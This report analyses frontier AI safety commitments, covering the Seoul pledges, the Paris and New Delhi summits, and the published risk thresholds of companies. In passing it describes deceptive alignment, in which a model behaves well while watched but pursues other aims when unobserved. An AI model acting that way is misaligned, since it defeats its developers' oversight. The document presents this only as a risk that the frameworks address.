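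In 2026, companies mostly changed existing frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. All five were already among the twelve companies METR counted in December 2025. METR now lists new versions of Anthropic's policy, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4, but gives no updated total for the signatories. The December count is therefore still the latest full one, and one of the missing companies may have published since. Legal deadlines have also changed the reason for publishing, and a company that updates its framework to meet one would probably have done so without any summit.

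Some published frameworks also leave out things the companies promised. In March 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, and conditions for halting development in seven. Leaving out capability thresholds is not necessarily a breach, because under the Seoul text a company can define its thresholds in other ways. The missing halt conditions are harder to excuse, because the companies had promised to set out when they would stop.

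### The Midas Project's grades

No government checked whether the companies had met the deadline, so the Midas Project (2025), a small non-profit that monitors technology companies, released a Seoul Commitment Tracker that graded each of the sixteen original signatories. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus, and six companies received an F.

The tracker covers both whether each company publicly fulfilled every component of the promise and how good its policy is. Ten of the sixteen companies did not fulfil every component. They included Mistral, which had published nothing, but also Meta, which had published a framework, and xAI, which had published a draft. The Midas Project judged the quality of a policy mainly on the document as written and, where there was evidence, on how the company had carried it out. A company could therefore complete every component and still get a mediocre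 grade. The Midas Project found risk thresholds vague and incomplete even at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

It did find strengths. Many companies addressed the misuse of models for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Some also covered autonomous models and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while its developers are watching but pursues other aims when unobserved.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, breaks the tracker's results down further: six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. In METR's count, ten of the original sixteen had published a framework or a draft, the same number that fully or partly met the commitments. The other six had published nothing or, in the case of IBM and Samsung, something narrower. They are probably the same six companies that received an F,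 though the matching numbers don't prove it.

The tracker's creator asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as one opinionated view of the policies. Another grader could weigh a vague threshold differently and give a C instead of a B-minus. The grades also depend heavily on the text of the policies, so a company could score well and later ignore or rewrite its policy. The Midas Project's announcement described the Seoul promise as one to implement "red line" policies, although the ten companies had only failed to complete a set of conditional thresholds and procedures.

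The finding on completeness is more reliable than the letter grades, because anyone can check whether a document exists and contains the promised parts.

### The Chinese signatories

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* records that none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a framework by December 2025, compared with twelve of the other seventeen. The paper adds that the problem is not specific to Chinese companies, and three companies is a very small sample.

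In January 2025 Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, suggested that the similarities between the Seoul commitments and the new Chinese domestic pledge could lead to further convergence among companies at the Paris summit. Two more Chinese companies then signed the Seoul text, but there was no convergence beyond that.

Chinese developers do face other safety requirements. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI capable of influencing public opinion have had to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. A company that has satisfied a regulator may see little point in also publishing a voluntary framework. But these assessments mostly concern content, such as whether a model upholds "core socialist values" or discriminates against people, so a model could pass and still be able to help a novice make a weapon.

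The domestic pledges come a little closer to the Seoul commitments. Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance were among the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 version, under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them throughout their life. In a new version, introduced at the World AI Conference in July 2025, companies also promised to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* suggests that this wording may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one. Neither version sets a point at which a company must stop.

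The closest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul framework came from outside the three Chinese signatories. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* as a model for other developers. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer should strengthen its protections and add oversight before continuing. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. One of the biological red lines is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents, which the framework pairs with specific tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skill. Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI could quickly have a respectable framework by adopting most of this.

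Some relevant testing also happens in China already. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could use a model to generate complete attack code. That is very close to a capability threshold for cyberattacks, and someone other than the developer ran the test.

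The companies still publish little of what they find. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without publishing the results, and a Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any risk evaluation results. The domestic arrangements cover much of the testing in the Seoul commitments, but they don't give the public a threshold to hold a company to.

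### How France changed the agenda

Observers, including the Institute for the Future of Work in its *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, had expected the French summit to build on the work of Bletchley and Seoul. France instead presented it as AI's version of the annual UN climate conferences. It invited participants from about a hundred countries and held several days of scientific and cultural events beforehand, along with a wide range of side events. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

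According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's article for RUSI, delegates heard in the opening address that existential risk was science fiction. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The organisers assigned the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, to a back room.

Company frameworks fared about as badly. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the summit programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the presentations took place offsite, in hotels around Paris, at events the participating organisations had hastily arranged themselves.

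Speakers did discuss the frameworks on the summit's first day, so the exclusion was not quite total. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Lisa Soder of the policy organisation Interface complained that the companies' documents were full of phrases like "we may decide" where citizens and governments needed something firmer. She wanted legislation to back the commitments. Sara Hooker, vice president of research at Cohere, said her company's response centred on privacy, security, data and the effects of AI across languages, whereas other companies concentrated on long-term risks that she called more "sci fi". She wished luck to the policymakers who would have to reconcile the different approaches.

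Hooker's comment illustrates a problem that a proper review could have addressed. Two companies had signed the same promise about severe risks but written about almost entirely different subjects. Reviewers might have asked each company which severe risks it had considered, why it had left others out, and how anyone would know if it had crossed a threshold. Panelists could air the complaint, but none of them had the job of going through the documents and reporting back.

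### The case for a wider summit, and the case against

The French had serious reasons for widening the agenda. Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, and Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry co-chaired the summit's working group on AI governance. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* lists security as one issue among many, alongside the environment, access to the technology, market competition, linguistic diversity, military use and the integrity of information. Most countries have no company near the frontier. They can't influence when a Californian company stops training its model, but their own ministries have to deal with the cost of access and the effect on jobs.

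Singh and Verdier also argue that governments should agree on what needs governing before they design a framework for it, and that public infrastructure, open standards and the spread of skills matter as much as texts and commitments. Someone who accepts this could reasonably think that a small group settled on the Seoul thresholds too early.

As part of its wider agenda, the summit launched an incubator for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, and leaders discussed AI's energy use at a summit for the first time. Wildeford welcomed Current AI, a foundation with $400 million in initial funding, part of which should help lower-income countries build AI into their development. He also thought French investment in AI was good for competition.

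But he and the other critics think that France neglected what only such a summit could do. A company that adopts a strict threshold by itself risks losing ground to rivals, and a government that imposes one may drive the work elsewhere. Wildeford argues that international summits exist for this kind of problem. Governments can use them to tell companies what outcomes they want and to press for clearer thresholds, better tests and plans for what to do when a model reaches a threshold. Transformer complains that Paris was supposed to build on the threshold commitments secured in Seoul but ignored them entirely. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

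The critics have the stronger argument on this narrow point. The event had days of side programme, and concern about jobs or energy was no reason to leave out a session on promises due that week. The governance group's remit also included safety frameworks. A stronger French reply would be that a summit of a hundred countries is a poor place to examine technical documents from a handful of companies, and some of the critics come close to agreeing. Campos and Touzet relay an Oxford report's proposal to split future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for public-interest uses. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and argues that trying to return the next summit to Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, because combining the two agendas would weaken both. He wants a separate process for security risks. He suggests it might also suit the United States better, since it would concern only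 the most advanced models and would not require broad regulation.

### The leaders' statement

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full. It covers access to AI, jobs, energy, market concentration and international cooperation. Only one paragraph refers to the earlier summits. In it, the leaders "commend" the role of Bletchley and Seoul in international cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there".

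The Paris statement only noted the company pledge, but leaders had done the same in the Seoul Declaration, so this was less of a retreat than it may seem. The governments' own plan, however, disappeared. The statement does not mention risk thresholds or the severe risks from biological weapons and loss of control that ministers had described nine months earlier. Its nearest equivalents are promises to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

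Experts who saw a leaked draft were furious about this before the summit began. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called the draft's failure to deal with catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". According to Transformer, the final text was identical to the draft.

The United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. Its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Campos and Touzet thought the refusal might show that the UK was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. They may be right, but none of the critics' accounts mentions a British proposal for the thresholds it had helped put on the agenda in Seoul.

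The United States had different objections. "I am not here to talk about AI safety," Vice President JD Vance told the summit, before attacking countries that wanted to impose burdensome regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that many observers guessed the American refusal had to do with the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. He also cites a report in *The Times* that the US had insisted on no references to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Of these three, the published statement omits only existential risk. More safety content would probably have made the text more attractive to Britain and less attractive to the US.

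Wildeford notes that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines had also backed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but did not sign in Paris. China signed in Paris, though it had not joined the ministers' statement in Seoul.

### What happened to the shared thresholds

The governance working group would have been a natural place to discuss any proposals from the ministers. It included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, and met for seven months. Its main product was a map of the issues that AI governance should cover. The group also discussed how to make different standards and policies work together, and Singh and Verdier describe these exchanges as important but "inconclusive". Shared thresholds would have needed agreement on this, since a threshold is only shared if companies in different countries test for it in roughly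 the same way.

The group also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives from international organisations' declarations about their own work. The rapporteurs decided not to publish it, because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify the declarations. They would have been in an even weaker position to verify a company's estimate of its residual risk.

Neither the leaders' statement nor the co-chairs' text contains a proposal for shared thresholds. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Campos and Touzet, Wildeford and Transformer all wanted more from Paris on safety, but none of them mentions such a proposal. Governments may have circulated a draft privately, or a proposal may have come later in another forum such as the OECD. If so, it has not become a common standard, since the 2026 study of cyber thresholds still found none.

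Just before the summit, on 7 February, the OECD launched something more modest, an online platform where AI developers can report how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic agreed in advance to submit reports by 15 April. All the companies answer the same questions in public, so their answers are directly comparable. Even Hooker, who doubted that voluntary commitments would lead to much, found this interesting. Comparing the answers could show that one company's precautions are weaker than another's, but the weaker company would not have to improve them.

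Even if the Paris statement had set a threshold, it might not have applied to most of the companies, because their promise to align their thresholds covers only agreements that their home governments have joined. Eleven of the twenty companies are based in the United States, which did not sign the statement. China did sign, but the three Chinese companies had not published any thresholds to align.

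## New Delhi 2026: new company pledges without risk thresholds

A year after the Paris summit, companies made new promises at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, but none of the promises concerned intolerable risk. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. Participating companies agreed to publish information about how people use their models and to improve their testing of the models across languages and cultures. Like the Seoul commitments, the new pledges are voluntary.

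### What the companies promised

The first pledge is about AI's effect on the economy. Companies will develop better measures of how AI spreads through the economy and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, adds that they may release the statistics themselves or through international collaborations. The aim is to give governments evidence about jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

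This could be quite useful to governments. If a company's records showed that small firms in Kenya had started using its model for most of their bookkeeping, the Kenyan government could start retraining bookkeepers before the change appeared in its employment figures. Only the company has those records, so no ministry could find this out as quickly by itself, and outsiders would struggle to check the published figures.

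A company's usage records could also help with intolerable-risk thresholds, because they would show roughly how often people ask for help with weapons or cyberattacks and how often the model's safeguards stop them. Estimates of residual risk depend on such figures, which outsiders almost never see. But the pledge covers economic use, so a company can keep it without publishing anything about misuse.

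The second pledge commits companies to work together on flexible tools and benchmarks for testing models in languages and regions that existing tests neglect. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak et al., 2026) explains why this is harder than translating English tests. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so a translated health test may leave out questions that Indian patients would ask. A model that produces fluent Tagalog might also give poor advice about reproductive health in the Philippines because it lacks information about the obstacles people face there.

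Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. They recommend involving local experts, as Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project did by working with Indian community health workers on a set of tests called Samiksha.

Better language tests might also make models safer. A company could check whether its model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Hindi or Swahili as in English, and correct its estimate of residual risk if the model doesn't. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the companies promised to do this.

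Neither pledge, as reported, describes a result that would require a company to change its plans. A company could find that its model gives bad medical advice in Tagalog, publish the finding and keep selling the model in the Philippines.

### Who joined

The Asia Group names eleven participants but introduces them with "including", so there may have been others. Seven had also signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, are Indian companies that had not. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names the same companies except Amazon and Cohere, so the evidence for those two is a little weaker.

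That leaves thirteen Seoul signatories off the list: 01.AI, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Some were active at the summit anyway. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote. G42 belonged to a group planning a supercomputer in India, and Nvidia was supplying around 21,000 chips to an Indian cloud company.

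By METR's count, all seven companies that joined both pledges had published a safety framework by December 2025, compared with five of the other thirteen. This difference is easy to overinterpret, because the biggest AI companies have policy teams and tend to sign most pledges that governments propose. Still, none of the eight companies without a framework signed the New Delhi pledge, so it did not bring them back into the process.

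Sarvam, an Indian signatory, launched two language models at the summit. The larger has 105 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) and supports 22 Indian languages. Gnani.ai, also an Indian signatory, launched a speech recognition model. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, so they would probably have required very little of either company. The language pledge suits them much better, since they may well know more than OpenAI does about testing a model in Indian languages.

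### The Seoul and New Delhi pledges compared

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | New Delhi commitments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier AI | Use of AI in the economy, and how well models work across languages and cultures |
| Thresholds | Each company defines the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated | None reported |
| Halt clause | No development or deployment if mitigations cannot keep risk below the threshold | None reported |
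| Deadline | Safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025 | Usage findings by the next summit, in June 2027; no date reported for the language tests |
| Means of checking | Companies' own public disclosures, with further detail for trusted actors "as appropriate" | Companies' own reports, through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework |

The Hiroshima framework is the OECD's reporting platform from February 2025, on which all companies answer the same questions. In this one respect, the New Delhi arrangement may be better than the Seoul one, which had no common format for company disclosures.

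The deadline for usage findings should also be easy to enforce, at least through embarrassment, because anyone will be able to check in June 2027 whether a company has published them. The Paris deadline worked in much the same way, and most of the leading developers met it.

Checking the quality of what companies publish will be harder. Bhatia and colleagues call the language pledge an essential first step but worry that it could turn into box-checking. They want independent evaluators, because some companies' access schemes for researchers let the company choose who evaluates its models. They also want companies to publish detailed results regularly, even from tests they run themselves. Critics found the same weaknesses in the Seoul commitments, under which each company estimates its own residual risk.

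Nolan calls the New Delhi pledges "a pair of safety commitments", which is a loose use of "safety". Nolan, Kumar and The Asia Group do not report any reference in the pledges to severe risks, thresholds or the promises that seven of the same companies had made in Seoul.

### The leaders' declaration

The governments' text is even further from the Seoul agenda. The full New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". It uses "voluntary" ten times and doesn't mention Seoul, Bletchley or Paris by name.

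The leaders come closest to the subject in the declaration's short passage on "secure and trusted AI", where they recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. Company safety frameworks would count as industry-led voluntary measures, but so would almost anything else a company chose to do. The leaders also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and good practice. It could be used to share tests for dangerous capabilities, but the leaders don't propose that.

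The ministry lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

| Region | Endorsing countries |
|---|---|
| Africa (12) | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania |
| Americas (15) | Bolivia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago, United States |
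| Asia and the Middle East (24) | Armenia, Bangladesh, Bhutan, Cambodia, China, India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal, Oman, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan, United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan |
| Europe (36) | Albania, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Russia, Serbia, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
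| Oceania (3) | Australia, Fiji, New Zealand |

Other sources give lower figures. Nolan counts 88 countries and organisations, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists 89 countries and the EU. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, put the number of endorsers at 91 by the second half of March. Governments probably kept joining after the summit.

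The United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. So did China, which had not joined the ministers' statement in Seoul. Its endorsers therefore include the home governments of all twenty Seoul signatories, which was not true of the Seoul ministers' statement or the Paris text. The declaration contains no risk threshold. If it had, the threshold could reasonably have been read as covering all twenty companies, even though the declaration isn't binding, because the Seoul commitments include wording on aligning with agreements that home governments have joined.

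### India's case for a development summit

India was the first country in the Global South to host one of these summits. A background paper from the government's Press Information Bureau describes AI as a national tool for spreading access to technology. Vaishnaw wanted what he called a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

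These priorities make sense for most of the governments in New Delhi. By Nolan's figures, the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Other governments have to worry about whether their hospitals can afford a model, whether the model understands their citizens, and whether a foreign supplier might withdraw access. On the last point, Mensch argued in his keynote that every organisation that depends on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button".

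Nidhi Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from Carnegie India, describes the change as an evolution. In her account, Bletchley created safety institutes and a scientific reporting process, Seoul linked the institutes and added the company commitments, and Paris brought in public interest and access to infrastructure. New Delhi then turned to the spread of AI and its results for development. On this view, India did not necessarily abandon safety, because the institutes and the scientific report continue between summits.

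There is also a good argument that wide participation is valuable in itself. If governments ever want a limit on dangerous capabilities to hold everywhere, they will need the cooperation of countries where developers could build data centres or move to escape the rules. Those countries have little reason to attend a meeting about the internal procedures of a few American companies, but they may attend one about health care and farming, and would then already be taking part when harder questions come up. According to The Asia Group, India's preference for non-binding frameworks made it easier for such different countries to join.

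Stuart Russell, who had been scathing about the Paris draft, was more positive about the New Delhi company pledges. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," he told Nolan. He hoped they would start a process leading to binding agreements under which governments ensure their people's safety.

The agreement of 90 countries on access to AI is only weak evidence that they could agree on a limit. The text they endorsed required almost nothing of them, which may be partly why so many endorsed it. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, used his speech to reject centralised oversight of AI and to encourage other countries to build on American technology. The United States might well not have signed a declaration with shared risk thresholds, since it did not sign the much milder Paris statement.

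### The missing follow-up

Critics can accept everything India wanted to add and still object to the reduced focus on safety. TIME recalled during the New Delhi summit that the summit series began as a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. DGA Group, a consultancy with no obvious stake in the safety debate, also observes in *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that AI safety was not a core theme, in contrast to Bletchley.

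By METR's count, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories still had no framework for severe risks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The ministers who had planned in Seoul to develop proposals for shared thresholds had not produced a common standard either. In their New Delhi declaration, the leaders neither asked the eight companies when they intended to publish nor set a new date for the ministers' plan.

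This complaint is stronger than the one about Paris. One host may have good reasons to change the programme, and the next host can pick up whatever it left out. But after two hosts in a row left out risk thresholds, companies could reasonably conclude that no government would use the summits to ask about them.

Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that people in the corridors discussed national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". The Global Call for AI Red Lines had asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, and New Delhi was the last summit in the series before that deadline. The summit's declaration included no red lines or thresholds.

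Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit, separately from the declaration, to do safety research and build expertise suited to developing countries. If it succeeds, more governments will have local experts who can identify flaws in a company's safety framework. Most of the endorsing countries are probably far from having such experts now.

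### Plans for Geneva in 2027

The next summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva, back to back with the AI for Good summit that the UN's telecommunications agency runs. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti set out two priorities in July: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI".

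In August the Swiss government added a motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, head of the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to lead work on these aims. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost at about six million Swiss francs and reports that sponsors will not be allowed undue influence on the event.

Safety is back among the stated priorities, but "safe use" is a vague term. It might cover little more than how hospitals and schools handle AI, while the Seoul thresholds concern what companies develop. On 6 July, Rösti spoke for about forty countries at a UN meeting on AI governance. The threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports. He also said that Switzerland wanted the Geneva summit to emphasise participation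 by everyone, including developing countries.

The Swiss plan is more promising on procedure. Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reports that officials say they will build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits, including Seoul, and want to establish "stable and effective processes" for international discussion. Such a process could include a standing agenda item in which companies report on what they promised at earlier summits, so that follow-up on the Seoul commitments no longer depends on each host's interests. The Swiss have not announced anything that specific, but anyone who wants such an item could ask for it at Road to Geneva, a planned series of preparatory events and consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*).

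The usage findings promised in New Delhi are due by the Geneva summit, so there will be one company deadline to check there. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. Two Seoul signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, are based in that country, and the institute had still not published a framework as of December 2025.

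## The thresholds companies published

The twelve companies that published frameworks set very different thresholds, and they disagree even on how bad an outcome has to be for a framework to cover it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's August 2025 framework (xAI, 2025) uses a far lower threshold, concentrating on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A cyberattack that killed nobody and caused $20 billion in damage would be at twenty times xAI's figure but well below OpenAI's.

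OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its other safety work covers many smaller harms, so a model that could cause them may still have safeguards outside this framework.

In May 2026 OpenAI adopted a second definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

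The capability levels in the two documents are almost the same, however. The top biological and cyber tiers in the newer framework repeat the wording of the Critical levels in the older one. OpenAI lowered the number of deaths from thousands to about fifty but didn't change the point at which a model counts as dangerous. The old levels may already have been strict enough to cover smaller attacks, or OpenAI may never have calculated its capability thresholds from an amount of harm.

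### What a model has to be able to do

Most companies base their thresholds mainly on tests of what a model can do, rather than on a death toll. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, which quotes the frameworks, these are levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set them, Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. It has separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

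The frameworks most often address the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The biological thresholds are the easiest to compare, and several also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (version 2.2) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Obtain and use a weapon |
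| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Magic | Non-experts, or experts | Make a viable pandemic agent, or a new threat in the case of experts |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon |
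| Microsoft, High | People with moderate skill, or experts | Develop and deliver a known threat, or a new one in the case of experts |

Companies mostly describe the amount of help with adjectives. Anthropic's level requires a model to help "significantly", while OpenAI and Microsoft both look for "meaningful" help. A novice's chance of success might rise from 1% to 2%, or from 1% to 30%, and a reasonable person could call either change meaningful. (Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.)

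OpenAI does use numbers when it tests for these capabilities. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives" can follow, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then weighs the evidence and advises the company's leadership. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold when it exceeds a preset score. That's sensible when the tests only roughly approximate a real attack, but it makes the decision hard for outsiders to check.

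OpenAI's most precise threshold concerns AI that improves AI. A model reaches the Critical level if it produces a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. People could disagree about what counts as a generation, but a company's release dates would give them a starting point. But OpenAI itself calls this a lagging indicator. The acceleration will have gone on for months by the time anyone can measure it. OpenAI's alternative test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", might give earlier warning but is much harder to define.

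OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it expected to update it before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity, in September 2026.

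Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to capabilities. It lists the outcomes and the "threat scenarios" that could lead to them, and Meta tests whether a model would contribute to a scenario. In one cyber scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, and does so at much lower cost or in much less time than would be possible without frontier AI. A tester could check the one-month criterion against the time human teams have spent on comparable flaws.

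### One model under three frameworks

Suppose testers find that a new model can help a well-funded team of trained biologists produce a known, highly lethal agent in months rather than years. The model can't help an untrained person, and it can't design anything new. An attack with the agent could kill 5,000 people, which is severe by any of the definitions above.

A model that only helps experts produce a known biological agent more quickly is below both thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High if it helps novices, and Critical if it helps an expert with a new threat or carries out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI used to have a "medium" level, and METR notes that o1-preview and o1-mini reached it because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels in 2025 because they had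 played no practical part in its decisions.

Meta would probably rate the same model as High. One of its scenarios is a well-resourced group of highly skilled people scaling up production of a high-impact agent. If the model could substantially contribute to that, Meta may deploy it only with mitigations that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Under xAI's August 2025 framework, its models should apply heightened safeguards, regardless of the user's training, to any request with a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of this kind of attack, and 5,000 deaths is far above a hundred.

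Now change the model so that it helps novices, with a cruder agent that might kill sixty people.

| Framework | Helps trained biologists; up to 5,000 deaths | Helps novices; about 60 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Below High, so no added biological safeguards required | High: safeguards required before deployment |
| xAI, August 2025 | Heightened safeguards for such requests | Below the figure of 100 deaths, though general safeguards against weapons requests apply |
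| Meta, version 2 | Probably High: deploy only with mitigations | High, if Meta classes the agent as medium-impact |

OpenAI treats the second model as the dangerous one, even though sixty deaths is far below its own definition of severe harm. Under xAI's figure, the dangerous one is the first. There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's emphasis on novices, since far more people have a basic technical education than can run a weapons programme, and the experts may succeed without any help. But a trained team is much more likely to carry out an attack that kills thousands, and helping it finish years earlier is significant. Google DeepMind's level refers to actors with low to medium resources, so it might also exclude a well-funded team.

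### How the frameworks score

A threshold matters little if the company has not committed to a response. METR's comparison also covers what happens if a company's safeguards are inadequate. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The companies had promised both in Seoul, but only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft included both in their frameworks. Cohere included neither.

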